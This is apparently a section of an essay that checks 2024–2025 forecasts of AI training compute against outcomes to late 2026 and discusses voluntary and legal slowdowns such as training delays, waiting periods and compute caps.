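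American data centres had about 40 GW of capacity. At 15 percent growth a year they would have 90 GW by 2030, and other uses would take 60 GW of that. If the largest AI company got a third of the remaining 30 GW and used 80 percent of its share for one run, that run would have 8 GW. This would just cover the 6 GW needed, provided the developer could spread the run over several sites.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
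|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not a supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Training compute would reach that level if it kept growing fourfold a year from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, so by Epoch's estimate the trend could continue through the decade. Epoch expected power to be the first constraint and chips the second, though it thought power would be easier to expand. It did not examine whether anyone would pay for such a run.

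### How the 2024 estimates look now

More than two years later, most of the supplies that Epoch AI examined have grown at least as fast as it expected:

| Quantity | 2024 expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the largest campus | 1–5 GW by 2030 | Just over 1 GW in November 2026 |
| Advanced packaging, wafers a month at the end of 2024 | 33,000–35,000 | About 37,500 |
| The same at the end of 2026 | About 87,000, at TSMC's planned 60% a year | About 100,000 expected |
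| High-bandwidth memory | 45–60% growth a year | Sales up 94% in 2025, partly from higher prices |
| Largest training run in mid-2025 | About 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on trend | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The result for total power depends on which estimate is used. The study projected that AI capacity in North America would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 6.5 GW two years later. The count based on chip sales suggests 15 GW for the United States alone, but EPRI's figure of 5 GW for August 2025 would put growth almost exactly on the projected path.

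According to the study, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalent chips. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, so the stock has to grow only 50 percent a year to reach 100 million by the end of 2029. It is currently growing much faster.

So far, packaging and then memory have held back chip output, while the largest sites have kept getting more power. The study identified packaging and memory as the chip industry's main constraints at the time, but ranked power as the tighter constraint for 2030, which may still prove right.

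Its main mistake in the other direction was to assume that companies could build gas plants in under two years for about $900 per kilowatt without carbon capture. Both figures were too low, given the five-year wait for large turbines and an estimated price of $2,500 per kilowatt. The study was right that developers could afford the power, but it did not account for how few turbines factories could make each year.

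The size of the largest training run is harder to check. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the reinforcement learning after the main training run. According to a reply to the post, this covers most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, but the most capable may have used more. On Epoch AI's fourfold trend, the largest run of late 2026 would take about 10²⁷ FLOP, and on the fivefold trend since Grok 4 it would take about 5 × 10²⁷. Both figures could be far too high for at least one leading developer.

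A shortage of chips can't be the whole explanation. With a million H100s at 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

10²⁶ / (10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds

or about three days. Anthropic probably had a little more than that amount of compute at the end of 2025. It must have used most of it for experiments, customers and other models. Lohn and Musser's prediction that efficiency would matter more than scale therefore looks better for individual models than for the industry's total compute.

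### The 2025 forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, relied more on trends. It assumed that recent growth would continue unless there was an obvious reason for it to stop, and then examined the possible reasons. It forecast a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, roughly 1,000 times the largest at the time, using about 10 GW. The most credible reasons it gave for a break from the trend were changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

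That is half the compute of the 2024 estimate but two thirds more power. One reason is that the 2024 study assumed runs would become three times as long, whereas the 2025 report described much longer runs as unlikely.

The forecast also depends on two growth rates that can't both continue for long. In 2025 a frontier run used about 2.5 percent of the installed chips while it was in progress. At fourfold growth a year, training compute needs five years to grow 1,000-fold. Installed compute was growing 2.3-fold a year and would grow only 64-fold in that time. If runs did not get longer, the largest one would need

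2.5% × 1,000 / 64 = 39%

of all AI chips. Epoch AI's own range for what one run could use in 2024 was 16 to 40 percent, so the forecast was feasible only if one developer got about as large a share as it considered possible.

Since then, installed compute has grown faster than expected. Li reports that the total stock increased 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If that rate continued, the required share would be 21 percent. AI developers' revenue has also grown faster than the forecast of threefold a year. Anthropic's rose from less than $9 billion a year in November 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. A year is too short to judge a forecast for 2030, but the early errors are all underestimates of growth.

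### Where the errors came from

Earlier sections discussed two more forecasts. The 2022 estimate that high-quality text would run out by 2024 was about four years too early, according to the estimate that replaced it. The lead-time forecast put Meta's Hyperion site about two years later than its current date.

| Forecast | Error so far | Growth was | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | At least 500-fold by 2021 | Slower | Ignored how fast budgets could grow |
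| CSET, 2022 | No growth rate to compare | Faster | Underestimated willingness to pay |
| Text stock, 2022 | About four years | Faster | Ignored substitutes for curated text |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Packaging about 15% higher; 1 GW campus four years before 2030 | Faster | Underestimated new supply |
| Lead times | About two years | Faster | Underestimated building speed |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Installed compute growth of 2.6× against 2.3× | Faster | Underestimated spending |

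OpenAI's 2018 trend is the clearest case of ignoring a limit on yearly supply, if money counts as a supply. Nobody ran out of chips or electricity in 2018. OpenAI compared the cost of a training run with total world spending on hardware, but overlooked how hard it would be to increase one project's budget about tenfold every year.

The text forecast is the clearest example of a failure to allow for substitution. The other underestimates have more to do with spending. Investors paid for more chips and buildings than forecasters had expected, and suppliers expanded. Solow's argument explains why suppliers expand when buyers offer more. But neither his argument nor the one in *Limits to Growth* can be used to predict how much AI buyers will want, and much of the error came from underestimating that demand.

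This record is a weak basis for choosing between them. Five of the six forecasts erred in the same direction, but at least five of six coin tosses land the same way 22 percent of the time. The forecasts also aren't independent, because CSET used OpenAI's trend, and Epoch AI's researchers produced or contributed to the last three in the table as well as the text forecast. Epoch AI also supplies most of the data on what happened, so an error in its counts could make its forecasts look better or worse.

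Hindsight affects the scores too. OpenAI gave no end date, so the size of its error depends on which year one checks, and it warned that past trends could not show how long growth would last. Epoch AI's ranges for 2030 are so wide that the outcome is likely to fall within them. For data, the upper figure is more than 3,000 times the lower one. A fairer test would use forecasts that gave probabilities for specific quantities and dates, and would score them only after those dates had passed.

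### Slowdowns by choice

All these forecasts concern how much compute developers could obtain or would pay for. Developers can also slow down because they think faster progress is dangerous. *The Limits to Growth* recommended a deliberate end to growth, but it included that decision in World3 as an assumption and did not predict whether anyone would make it. In Solow's argument, people use less of a resource because scarcity raises its price, not because they think using it is dangerous.

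The first pauses in 2026 were short. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, led OpenAI to pause model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic temporarily changed its pace around the start of September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

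Amodei, who had helped measure the 2018 trend and now runs Anthropic, called that month for slower improvement in AI capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. In late November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining (the main phase of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives two main reasons for the delay, which were to protect the model's weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. No security incident prompted the delay.

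Such a delay would barely show in the compute data. If the compute in a developer's training runs grows fivefold a year, starting a run six weeks late leaves the developer 17 percent below trend until it catches up. Installed compute does not change, because the chips can do other work in the meantime.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also expects a small effect on capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the run can start in January with better methods. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay can erase much of one company's lead without changing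 much for the industry.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier developers wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect on the arrival of superintelligence using the AI Futures Project's model:

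| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months, for 60–90 days | 126 days |

A waiting period has more effect than one late training run because it recurs with each new model. The effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates rest on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large.

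*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. The proposed legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Most of these requirements would take time but wouldn't limit compute. The exception is the government's power to block frontier training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that states should be free to impose stricter rules, so developers could face further limits even if Congress did little.

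Lifland would go further and cap the compute that companies use for AI research. By Solow's reasoning, the scarcity created by a legal cap would give developers a strong reason to get more from each operation, as Chinese developers have done in response to export controls.

Such a limit would probably also be hard to enforce. At 40 percent of peak speed, about 29,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic's figure, in 100 days. That is around 0.2 percent of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large clusters would miss dangerous models trained on smaller ones. As algorithms replace more compute, inspectors would have to find smaller clusters.
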